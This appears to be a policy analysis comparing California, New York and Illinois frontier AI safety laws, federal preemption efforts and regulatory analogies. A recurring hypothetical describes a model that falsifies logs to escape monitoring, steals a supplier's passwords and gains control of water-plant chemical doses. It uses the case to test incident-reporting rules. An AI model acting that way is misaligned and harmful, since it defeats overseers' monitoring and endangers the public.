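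The contrast is useful because the regulators were largely the same. But insurers were failing more often by the time Executive Life collapsed, which might have led to reform anyway. NAIC had also adopted its accreditation standards before the collapse. Congress's earlier hearings therefore better explain why the scheme began, while the collapse may explain why states then took it more seriously.

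Experience under the Clean Air Act suggests that threatening states with federal sanctions works when the threat is credible, but a threat over one part of a programme doesn't necessarily improve the rest. States usually submitted acceptable plans before the deadline for sanctions. They were less reliable about inspections. EPA applied its inspection standards inconsistently, and if it had revoked a state's authority, it would have had to do the work itself.

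The cybersecurity grants show that governments will join a programme without a threat if it pays them to do something they already want to do. States faced no threat that federal officials would take over their computer networks if they declined. The grants can't show whether states would have used the money better under such a threat.

Europe's paper industry is the best counterexample. *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Héritier and Eckert, 2008) compared voluntary environmental schemes in the paper and PVC plastics industries. Both industries acted because they feared new or stricter laws, but neither then faced strict government monitoring or penalties. The plastics scheme performed poorly, but the paper scheme did well because companies had strong market incentives to make it work.

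The threat of legislation prompted the paper scheme, so the scheme is only a partial counterexample. It shows that a scheme can continue without close government control if its members gain enough from it. Insurance accreditation may have lasted for the same reason, since insurers save time when other states trust their home regulator. But Congress continued to examine state insurance regulation, so the threat of a federal takeover never disappeared entirely.

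A threat of legislation is also weaker when the people making it disagree. Héritier and Lehmkuhl found this in the European Commission, where the environment department preferred legislation and the enterprise department preferred self-regulation. Companies therefore had less reason to fear a law. States might react the same way to a Congress divided over whether federal AI rules should be a floor or a ceiling.

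For frontier AI, the threat of a federal takeover would worry only states that have something to lose. Insurance commissioners had departments and staff to defend in 1988. Ohio has no comparable office for frontier AI, so its officials might welcome a federal agency that did the work for them, and the threat would do little to get them to regulate. California would care more. It has already passed a law without federal pressure, though the threat might discourage it from neglecting that law.

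### What an equivalent for frontier AI would need

A shared reporting form would be the easiest first step. Suppose one developer tells California that its model stole passwords from a supplier, and another tells New York about a theft from the same supplier. If both reports name the supplier in the same field, an analyst could connect them in minutes. The form should also cover what the model did, when staff noticed, whether they have contained it, and which outside systems may be at risk.

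NAIC built databases of every insurer's financial statements and checked them for errors and signs of fraud. States would need a similar database for AI incidents, and someone to update the reporting form as models change. They would also need matching confidentiality rules, because otherwise a report that one state keeps secret could become public in another. In the water-utility case, such a system could warn the dozen states at risk, but only if the rules specified when their emergency managers would receive the report.

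Accreditation would be harder to transfer to frontier AI. Insurers are headquartered in many states, so each regulator examines some companies and relies on other regulators for the rest. American frontier developers are concentrated in California, so its office would do most of the examining. An accrediting body would at first have only a few offices to accredit. It might be most useful for helping officials from New York, Illinois and other states check whether they can trust California's work.

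The accrediting body should test what an office can do as well as whether its state has passed the right laws. Reviewers could give the office's staff a set of model logs containing a concealed break-in and see whether they find it. An office where nobody can read the logs would fail, even if its state had an excellent statute. This would address the auditors' complaint that insurance accreditation couldn't show whether an accredited department was effective.

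On-call federal evaluators would help the states that fail such a test. A state that received a worrying report could ask a federal team to examine the model, and would still decide what to do about the findings. Sharing a team would also save money when incidents are rare and experts are expensive. As a hypothetical example, if a specialist costs $500,000 a year, a national team of 12 would cost $6 million a year, while four specialists in every state would cost $100 million.

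The evaluators would need legal access to the developer's model and records, which a state's invitation alone might not give them. They would also need a rule for deciding which case comes first if several states ask for help at once. Above all, they would need secure funding for several years, because frontier developers can offer them steady, well-paid jobs, and few would stay on a federal team that might close at the next government shutdown.

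## How far have states aligned their frontier AI laws by themselves?

California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws whose definitions and duties match closely, often word for word. The federal government did not draft a model text or pay the states to adopt one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, finds the "same core regulatory template" in all three. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), lawyers at another firm, instead wrote in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois had added to an "emerging patchwork".

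Illinois became the third state with a comprehensive frontier safety law in July 2026. State legislators introduce hundreds of AI bills each year, but most are on other subjects. California alone had already enacted several laws on other AI subjects, including one on digital replicas of dead people, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. A company that sells many kinds of AI product may well face a patchwork of state laws across those subjects, but the total number of AI bills is not evidence that the frontier laws conflict.

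### Three laws compared

The table compares frontier AI legislation from California, New York and Illinois. The text of California's statute is from GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). New York's entry is the RAISE Act as amended by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and Illinois's is SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* is the source for the Illinois penalties and enforcer.

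| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | Those training a model with more than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue ("large" developers) | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Same thresholds |
| Published safety framework | Large developers, on ten topics | Same ten topics, "in detail" | Same ten topics, from 1 January 2028 |
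| Critical safety incident | Tampering with or theft of a model's weights, or loss of control, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception of the developer that materially increases catastrophic risk | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting it | 15 days; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk |
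| Independent audit | None | None | Every year for large developers, from 1 January 2028 |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Effective date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties a year later |

A large developer can write one framework for all three states if the framework is as detailed as New York requires. Each state also requires a transparency report when a new model is released, and one report can satisfy all three if its risk summaries are machine-readable, as Illinois requires.

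New York adds a registration system. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a large developer to file a statement of its ownership and contacts and renew it every two years. The developer must also pay a share of the cost of the state's new AI office. The office itself can fine a company $1,000 for each day a statement is missing. Illinois has a similar system but requires the statement every year.

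The three laws also have the same gap. They require every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to report critical safety incidents, but they impose civil penalties only on large developers. A developer with $400 million in revenue that concealed an incident would break all three laws and owe no penalty under any of them.

### How the text travelled

When Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, he called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had already passed the RAISE Act in June, and that version was stricter in some respects. It barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the text on CounselStack, a legal research site. It also used a different test for coverage, under which a model had to exceed both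 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole text of the RAISE Act. Legislators at first would not accept that much weakening, but their leaders then won some provisions back, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it in the new year, an arrangement known in New York as a chapter amendment. She signed the rewrite on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

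New York's rewrite repealed the earlier article and replaced it with mostly Californian wording. The legislature also borrowed from California's law in its opening findings. Both laws list "wildfire forecasting and prevention" among the benefits of AI, though wildfires are a much bigger concern in California.

New York gave up its ban on deploying dangerous models, and none of the three states now has one. It also accepted a narrower definition of an incident. The repealed definition, also on CounselStack, covered the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which let whoever holds them run the model) and the critical failure of a developer's controls, if either gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The final law counts the theft of weights only if it leads to death, injury or catastrophic harm. If a criminal gang copied a frontier model's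 weights and had not yet used them, the original New York law would probably have required a report, but none of the three current laws would.

Some of New York's own ideas survived, including the 72-hour deadline. The final law also created the new office within the Department of Financial Services and gave it power to make rules. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger guardrails. New York's law therefore resembles California's partly because of lobbying. Developers preferred following California's rules in both states to facing stricter ones in New York.

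Illinois legislators considered several models. One bill, the *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), borrowed the full title of California's SB 53 and turned CalCompute, the public computing project proposed in that law, into "ILCompute". Another, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, combined frontier safety with rules for chatbots that children use.

The bill that passed in Illinois, SB 315, takes its definitions and framework topics from California's law and follows New York's on the reporting deadline, registration system and penalties. It also protects employees who report dangers, as California does but New York's AI law does not. The first version that the Illinois Senate passed repeated what looks like a drafting error in New York's law, the undefined phrase "large frontier model". New York penalises anyone who operates such a model without a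 current disclosure statement, but its law defines only a "frontier model" and a "large frontier developer".

Illinois politicians openly acknowledged borrowing from other states. The Illinois Senate GOP told constituents in *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) that the state's law followed those of California and New York. The Daily Herald described Governor JB Pritzker's signature as part of a push for a "state-driven national framework".

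### Audits in Illinois, auditors in California

Illinois's largest addition is the annual audit. From January 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor who understands frontier model safety. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law. To protect its secrets, the developer can make the auditor read on its premises or restrict note-taking.

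The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework rules, explains any material deviation and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

An audit would catch a company that promised to test whether its models could help with bioweapons and then skipped the tests, but it might miss a company that promised very little. The law requires the auditor to check compliance but does not clearly require a judgment on whether the framework is good enough.

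California's legislators considered compulsory audits before Illinois did. Steptoe notes that earlier California proposals included third-party audits and a "kill switch", but SB 53 left both out. SB 53 requires the developers it covers to describe how they use outside assessors, but allows them to use assessors sparingly.

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditors. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state registry of auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Senate Bill 813 creates another category of auditor, the "independent verification organization", for bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria for designating these organizations and the procedures for suspending or removing them, according to the text in GovBuddy's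 *SB 813* (2026). Both laws cover AI generally, including frontier models.

SB 813 states that no developer has to hire one of these organisations, and it offers only a modest incentive to do so. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court may treat an audit that followed the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

The Illinois and California laws could work better together than either would alone. Illinois requires audits but has no procedure for approving auditors in advance. California will approve verifiers, although it does not require anyone to use them, so a San Francisco developer could hire a California-designated verifier for its Illinois audit. SB 813 also requires the agency to avoid duplicate work where practicable, including by accepting audits a company has obtained under similar requirements elsewhere.

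However, Illinois's audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, the same day California's criteria for verifiers are due. Verifiers will then need time to apply, so firms that no state has vetted may conduct the first Illinois audits.

### Accepting federal rules and overriding local ones

SB 53's equivalence clause lets a developer meet California's reporting duty by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the Office of Emergency Services has designated. The federal text must be substantially equivalent to California's requirements or stricter, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. If the text later stops meeting these conditions, the Office must withdraw the designation.

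Federal officials could therefore align California's reporting with a national system by issuing guidance, without an act of Congress, but they could not use the clause to weaken California's rules. This is bottom-up coordination, because the state legislature has decided in advance which federal rules it will accept.

New York and Illinois copied the clause but changed its terms. Suppose a federal agency published guidance that developers should report incidents within ten days. California could accept it, but New York and Illinois probably could not, because both require reports within 72 hours. If the agency shortened the deadline to 72 hours, New York could accept it too. Illinois still could not, because it accepts a federal rule only if the rule also requires independent audits equivalent to its own.

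A developer that follows a qualifying federal rule counts as complying with the whole Illinois Act, but in California and New York it is excused only from the state's incident-reporting rules. Illinois must also designate any federal text that qualifies, while the other two states may choose whether to do so.

A federal rule can qualify under California's clause even if it doesn't require developers to report to the state. A developer could then report an incident in San Francisco only to the federal government, and California's Office of Emergency Services would learn of it only if a federal official passed the report on. New York fixed this weakness. Under New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), a developer using the federal route must send New York a copy at the same time. Illinois legislated after New York but did not adopt this requirement.

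California's SB 53 overrides any local rule from 2025 onwards that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where the company in the water-utility case is based, therefore could not pass an ordinance requiring a report on the false logs within a day. Illinois bars local regulation of frontier models in general, whether or not it concerns catastrophic risk. New York's amending act has no such bar.

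California's bar on local frontier AI rules is both a mandate and a ceiling that the state imposes on its own local governments. The anti-commandeering rule does not prevent this because it limits only Congress. Companies argue for a national ceiling on much the same grounds that a state can use to argue for a local one. But California barred local rules in the same Act that set a state standard, so its cities lost a regulatory power that the state had already used.

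### One incident, four reports

The water-utility case shows how the three laws would work together. Suppose it happens in 2027, and the company is a large developer that also runs the model in its New York and Chicago offices. At 5 p.m. on Monday 1 March, its safety team concludes that the model has been falsifying logs to escape monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. At noon on Wednesday, engineers discover that the model can change the chemical doses at several water plants, which puts lives at imminent risk.

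| Due by | Law | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 4 March, noon | All three, because of the imminent risk | An appropriate authority, such as a police or public safety agency with jurisdiction |
| Thursday 4 March, 5 p.m. | New York | The AI office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Thursday 4 March, 5 p.m. | Illinois | The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and separately the Attorney General |
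| Tuesday 16 March | California | The Office of Emergency Services |

The three ordinary reports, which go to four offices, almost entirely duplicate one another. Each state's reporting system must collect the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The company could write one report and send it to all four offices on Thursday afternoon.

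None of the three laws forces the company to break another, and a company that meets the shortest deadline meets them all. It is harder to decide when the reporting period begins. California counts from the day the developer discovers the incident, while New York and Illinois count from when it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. A cautious company might want ten days to find out whether the false logs increased the risk of a catastrophe. Waiting that long could be acceptable in California but a week late in New York. All three states let a developer amend its report, so the safest course is to file early and correct mistakes afterwards.

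If the company did not report to any of the three states, it would face a maximum penalty of $1 million in each for a first violation. The $3 million total is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the leading developers.

The emergency notice requirement is less clear. Each law requires the company to tell "an authority" appropriate to the incident, so one call might satisfy all three. But none specifies which authority is appropriate when the threatened water plants are in a dozen states. A company might comply by calling the San Francisco police, even though that wouldn't help an engineer at a plant in Ohio.

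The states may not be able to fill that gap easily. New York's office can pass a report to other governmental entities at its discretion, and these seem to include Ohio's emergency managers. California and Illinois let officials forward reports to the state's legislature and governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", but that phrase may mean only the state's own agencies. Four offices would have the same report, but only one would have clear authority to warn Ohio directly, and none would be required to.

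Routine filings produce more duplication than incident reports will. Each law requires a large developer to send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A developer covered by all three states' laws would therefore file 12 summaries a year, or 200 if all fifty states adopted the same rule. The extra 188 would mostly be copies, but each state would have to store and protect the ones it received.

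### Learning or patchwork?

States have had very little experience with frontier AI laws to learn from, although supporters of state action often describe states as laboratories that learn from one another. Hochul agreed to adopt most of California's text 13 days before SB 53 took effect, and Pritzker signed the Illinois law six months after SB 53 took effect. California's first public summary of incident reports is due in January 2027, and New York's and Illinois's follow in 2028 and 2029. New York's 72-hour deadline had not yet come into force when Illinois chose the same one, so Illinois could not have based its choice on 72 hours having worked better than 15 days.

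Legislators learned mostly political and practical lessons from SB 53. It showed that a frontier bill could win a governor's signature after Newsom vetoed a stricter one, SB 1047, in 2024, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. It also gave drafters in other states definitions of difficult terms that they could reuse. Reusing text saves work, but it can spread mistakes as well as good ideas. For example, three states have now left out the theft of model weights, which may be a mistake.

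Illinois seems to have partly learned from other states' laws and partly simply copied them. Its legislators took New York's stricter deadline and added audits, which suggests that they compared the available texts. But they also kept California's weaker terms for sharing reports, even though New York had already improved on them.

A company can comply with the current frontier laws in all three states by following the strictest version of each duty, and Illinois's audit is the only large duty that just one state imposes. Sending the same report to four offices is a small expense for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The complaint that these laws form a patchwork is therefore weak. Levi and colleagues have a better case if "patchwork" means separate enforcement, because three attorneys general could interpret "materially increased catastrophic risk" differently, and a developer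 might not learn of the differences until one of them sued.

The laws could also diverge further, because no state has promised to keep its law consistent with the others. *Rulemaking authority* (New York State Senate, 2026) allows the New York office to consider new reporting and publication requirements, such as information after an incident. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. If the California legislature raised the threshold to 10^27 operations, New York and Illinois would still use 10^26 until they changed their own laws. Federal law requires states that adopt California's car standards to copy them exactly, but no similar requirement applies to frontier AI.

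The three states are also unusually willing. Each has a Democratic governor who wanted to act while Washington had not. On signing the audit laws, Newsom called for sustained action "from every level of government", according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). SB 813's author, state senator Jerry McNerney, said in a release from his office that California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to. As in the hazard studies, these governments were committed to the aim and so did not need coercion. Their agreement is weak evidence of what a reluctant state would do.

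Utah is a partial exception. HB 286, the Republican bill that used California's thresholds and 15-day deadline, suggests that the template can appeal to legislators in both parties. But the bill failed after the White House opposed it, so it is not evidence that a Republican state will enact the template.

A state that considers a frontier AI bill in 2027 will have three enacted laws to draw on. Another duty to publish a safety framework would add little, but incident reports are confidential, so a state that wants to receive them has more reason to legislate. It could start with New York's 72-hour reporting deadline, its wider power to share reports and its rule on copies of federal filings. The provision that would help most in the water-utility case would require the office that receives a report to warn other states at risk, and the state would have to draft that provision itself.

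## What has federal pressure on state AI laws achieved?

From mid-2025 to December 2026, the federal government tried to stop states from regulating AI, although it had not passed a safety law of its own. The pressure had little visible effect on frontier AI laws, since California, New York and Illinois all completed theirs in that time. Colorado replaced a different kind of AI law after the Justice Department sued, but its governor had doubted that law from the start.

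### Two failures in Congress

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, and it went into that year's budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) reports that 17 Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders opposing the moratorium four days before the vote.

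Supporters then tried to put the moratorium into the annual defence bill. In late November, 36 attorneys general and a coalition of 300 state policymakers wrote to Congress to oppose it, and Republicans had dropped the provision by 3 December.

The Senate vote doesn't show that 99 senators would oppose every form of preemption. The proposed ban offered no federal standard in place of the state laws, and a senator who wanted a single national rule could still object to ten years with no rule at all.

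### Executive Order 14365

Donald Trump turned to his own powers about a week later. The text of his order, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), called on Congress to pass a "minimally burdensome national standard". Until Congress did so, federal agencies were to act against the state laws he considered most onerous. Trump signed it on 11 December 2025, which gives these deadlines:

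| Agency | What Trump ordered | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 |
| Commerce Department | Bar states with listed laws from leftover broadband money, as far as federal law allows | 11 March 2026 |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law | Explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs | 11 March 2026 |
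| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws | 90 days after Commerce publishes its list |

The task force may argue that a state law burdens interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal regulations or is unlawful for some other reason. Each argument must rest on a law other than the order itself. The Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, but the state replaced the Act before any court ruled. At the end of November 2026, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the task force would win or lose a case before Congress passed a statute.

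The Commerce Department's list has no legal force over state laws either. It identifies laws for the task force to challenge and states that should lose money. Trump required it to include laws that make models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. Commerce officials could try to include frontier laws in the second category, because those laws require developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, but they would have to argue that these requirements violate developers' freedom of speech.

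Much more money was at stake in the broadband condition. A state with a listed law would lose its "non-deployment" funds, the part of its federal broadband grant left after paying to build networks. Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026) put the national total at about $21 billion, half the programme's budget. New Hampshire had nearly $200 million left, more than ten times the $18.6 million it received for construction, according to Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026).

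In early September, the Commerce Department announced that states could spend some of the leftover money on a new round of construction. By the end of the month, it still had not issued guidance on other uses, and six senators wrote to ask for it. That guidance would also have to identify the states that were ineligible because of their AI laws. A state with no AI laws was waiting for it just like California, so it had gained nothing by not passing any, and a threat to withhold money is weaker when the states that comply aren't paid either.

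Trump also told every agency to consider putting a similar condition on its discretionary grants. A state with an existing law that conflicted could qualify by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant period. California could then keep SB 53 on the books while developers knew that the state would not fine them, a retreat that would not show up in a count of repealed statutes.

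The instruction to the FCC most directly targets frontier laws, since a federal reporting standard for AI models would cover the same ground as SB 53. However, the FCC's deadline depends on the Commerce list, and the order requires the agency only to consider adopting a standard. The FCC regulates communications networks, so a court might well doubt that Congress gave it power over AI developers. EPIC had already objected in December 2025 to what it saw as an FCC attempt to preempt state AI policy through a proceeding on wireline networks.

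If the FCC adopted a reporting standard as strict as California's, the state could accept it under SB 53's equivalence clause, without preemption. A "minimally burdensome" standard would probably be less strict, in which case its effect on SB 53 would depend on whether the FCC had the power to override state law.

### The FTC's theory and the White House framework

The FTC acted almost four months late. Its commissioners voted 2 to 0 on 1 July 2026 to propose a policy statement, and the agency took public comments until the end of the month (FTC, 2026). The statement was still a proposal in late November.

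The FTC argues that consumers expect an AI system to give the best answer it can, without a hidden agenda. As National Law Review's *Caught in the Middle* (2026) explains, the FTC thinks a company may deceive its customers if it secretly alters a model's answers, even to comply with state law. For example, the FTC could sue a company that adjusts a hiring tool to favour some applicants because it fears liability in Colorado, but still sells the tool to employers as a neutral judge of merit. Because the FTC would be putting pressure on the company, it doesn't need authority over Colorado.

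This theory leaves companies an easy way to satisfy both governments. Moriarty (2026) points out in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that the theory concerns the claims companies make about their models, so a company could avoid the charge of deception by clearly disclosing the adjustment. If that disclosure lets a company obey both laws, there is little conflict to justify overriding the state law. Moriarty also finds that the FTC statement makes no serious case for preemption. EPIC argues that a company is more likely to deceive consumers by ignoring state AI laws than by following them.

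Even if a court accepted the FTC's argument, frontier safety laws would be largely unaffected, because a developer can publish a framework and report incidents without changing its model's answers.

On 20 March 2026, the White House published a legislative framework that again sought a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Trump's order had barred the framework from proposing to override lawful state rules on child safety, AI data centres (except for general permitting reforms) or a state's own use of AI. The order allowed for other exemptions but did not name frontier safety as one. The exemptions applied only to what the White House could recommend to Congress, so the task force could still sue a state over a child safety law.

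EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". Congress had not turned it into law by December, and a bipartisan draft that dealt with preemption had stalled over the summer, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026).

### Why Colorado changed its law

Colorado provides the best evidence that federal pressure worked. Its AI Act of 2024 was the first general state AI law, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). It required companies to guard against "algorithmic discrimination", such as a system that unfairly rejects some groups of applicants for jobs or loans. Its duties depended on how people used a system, regardless of how much computing power went into training it, and it did not address catastrophic risk, so it was not a frontier safety law.

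Trump singled out the Act in his order, claiming that it might force models to give false results to treat protected groups equally. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. On 14 May 2026, before any ruling, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers. According to Moriarty, existing civil rights laws set the standard for bias under the new law. EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

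Polis, a Democrat, had disliked the Act for two years, so the timing alone doesn't show that the lawsuits worked. When he signed it in 2024, he told legislators that he had "reservations" and feared it would hamper innovation. Joe Biden was president then, so the Trump administration cannot have caused those doubts.

Governors elsewhere had similar doubts. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging*, reports that they vetoed or otherwise derailed several broad AI measures because they thought the measures were too burdensome for the industry. Texas legislators introduced a bill much like Colorado's in December 2024, but the version that took effect in January 2026 was narrower. The legislators must have settled its terms before Trump signed Executive Order 14365.

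The effect of federal pressure is harder to separate from that of industry lobbying, because xAI and the Justice Department were both challenging the Act in court. If xAI had sued alone, Colorado would still have faced the cost of defending the law and the risk of losing. Companies would probably have lobbied for a weaker law even without federal help, as they did in New York.

Federal pressure most plausibly helped people in Colorado who already wanted to weaken the 2024 Act, much as the threat of Clean Air Act sanctions could help state officials who already wanted cleaner air. The order applied to California too, but Newsom was proud of SB 53 and the state kept it. Colorado would very likely have changed its law even without the Justice Department's suit, though perhaps later or by less.

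Replacing the Act did not satisfy the administration. Seven weeks later, the FTC centred its proposal on the rules Colorado had already repealed, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). The FTC also criticised the new law, because an AI company can still be liable if a customer uses its product in a way that discriminates. Other states may conclude that a partial concession won't protect them.

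### The states that legislated anyway

Hochul signed New York's original frontier bill eight days after the executive order and signed the final version a week after the White House published its framework. In July, Pritzker signed the Illinois law, which includes a new audit duty. If the order was meant to stop states from adding frontier duties, it failed in Illinois.

Connecticut passed a broad AI bill, SB 5, with support from both parties. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, opposed it at a hearing in March and in May asked Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, to veto it, but he signed it. The law deals with chatbots, hiring tools and children's social media feeds, and has provisions on frontier developers, according to Taft's *Big Long List Of AI Laws*.

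Resistance also came from Republican-led Florida, which in June became the first state to sue OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, claiming that the company had knowingly released an unsafe product. Three months later, the state's attorney general asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. Granting that request would impose more on a frontier developer than any of the three frontier laws does. A state can also sue without passing an AI statute that the Commerce Department could put on its list.

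The order did not stop legislators from introducing AI bills. EPIC counted about 1,400 state AI bills in roughly the first half of 2026, compared with just over 1,200 in all of 2025. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) gives a higher count of more than 1,800 bills in 46 legislatures by July. But introducing a bill takes little effort, and most bills in 2025 did not become law. CCIA counted 131 laws enacted that year out of 1,134 bills, which is less than 12%.

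Jones (2026) reports in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* that CCIA described state regulation as expanding in 2026. CCIA is a trade group that wants Congress to override state laws, so it has a reason to emphasise their growth, but Levy also found that six months after the order, states were increasingly regulating AI. He adds that their newer bills were more targeted than the broad ones that had failed. Federal pressure may have contributed to this shift, though governors had been rejecting broad bills for their own reasons.

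### Did the White House stop Utah's bill?

Utah's HB 286, the Republican bill that followed California's law, is the most likely example of a frontier AI bill that federal pressure stopped. Republican legislators have more to lose than Democrats from a public quarrel with a Republican president, so the White House's objection probably had more influence in Utah than it would have had in California.

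White House opposition could plausibly have caused Utah's HB 286 to fail, but the sequence of events doesn't prove it. By EPIC's count, more than 80% of state AI bills fail, and the White House presumably never mentions most of them. Utah's senators may have had their own objections or given priority to other bills. Evidence that a senator supported HB 286 until the White House opposed it would make the case stronger.

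There is even less reason to think the White House changed the mind of the bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia. In December, he was still defending state AI laws on the grounds that Congress had failed to act. If he did stop pushing the bill, he may have decided he didn't have the votes. The White House could have caused that by persuading his colleagues.

The larger difficulty is that successful deterrence often leaves no record. Suppose legislators planned to introduce one frontier AI bill in each of 12 states in 2026, but dropped five of them after reading the executive order. A legislative database would list only the other seven, and a researcher might conclude that the order had deterred nobody. To find the five dropped bills, the researcher would need to interview legislators or see their abandoned drafts.

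Federal pressure may also have encouraged some states to act sooner. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) reports that Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, warned in May that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits. A state legislator who wants to keep the power to regulate could draw the same conclusion and pass a law before Congress acts.

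Federal officials had some of the advantages that helped the drinking-age law succeed. They could easily see whether a state had passed an AI law, and a state could comply by doing nothing. But they lacked a credible sanction. Withdrawing broadband money could still become one if the Commerce Department names ineligible states and starts paying the others. Researchers could then check whether states with more money at stake became less likely to pass AI laws, which would be much better evidence than a count of bills.

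State politics have also changed since the order. Democrats gained six governorships in November 2026, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments, according to Lau and colleagues. The new officials may be more committed to regulating AI than the people they replaced, so more AI laws in those states in 2027 wouldn't prove that the federal threat had been empty from the start.

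### One national rule or many

The administration argues that fifty sets of rules make compliance difficult, particularly for start-ups, and could cause the United States to lose its lead over foreign competitors. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the result as an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime". Trump also objected in the order that some states regulate conduct beyond their borders.

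These arguments are stronger against state AI laws as a whole than against the frontier laws. A small company selling a hiring tool across the country may have to follow different rules in several states. But the heaviest duties in the frontier laws apply only to very large developers, which can use one safety framework in all three states. The Supreme Court's decision on California's pork law is also an obstacle to the complaint that states are regulating beyond their borders.

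CCIA's chief economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that, more than 90%, is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI. That revenue depends on how much state laws slow adoption, for which he used CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also covers every kind of state AI law, so it is of little use for estimating the cost of a frontier reporting duty.

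EPIC replies that most state AI bills deal with narrow uses, and that California has some of the most AI laws in the country and still hosts most American AI companies. The California example is weaker than it seems, because a company with thousands of staff in San Francisco may put up with a costly law rather than move. EPIC argues more convincingly that an agency cannot override state law with a policy statement, and that an administration that wants preemption must get it from Congress. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, also told the May panel that preemption authority ultimately lies with Congress.

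State officials are also asking for federal action, but on different terms. In late September 2026, 26 attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to require safety testing and uniform incident reporting, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026). They also asked Congress not to preempt state laws and to let states enforce the federal rules alongside their own. They would therefore accept a common federal standard, as long as states could set stricter ones.

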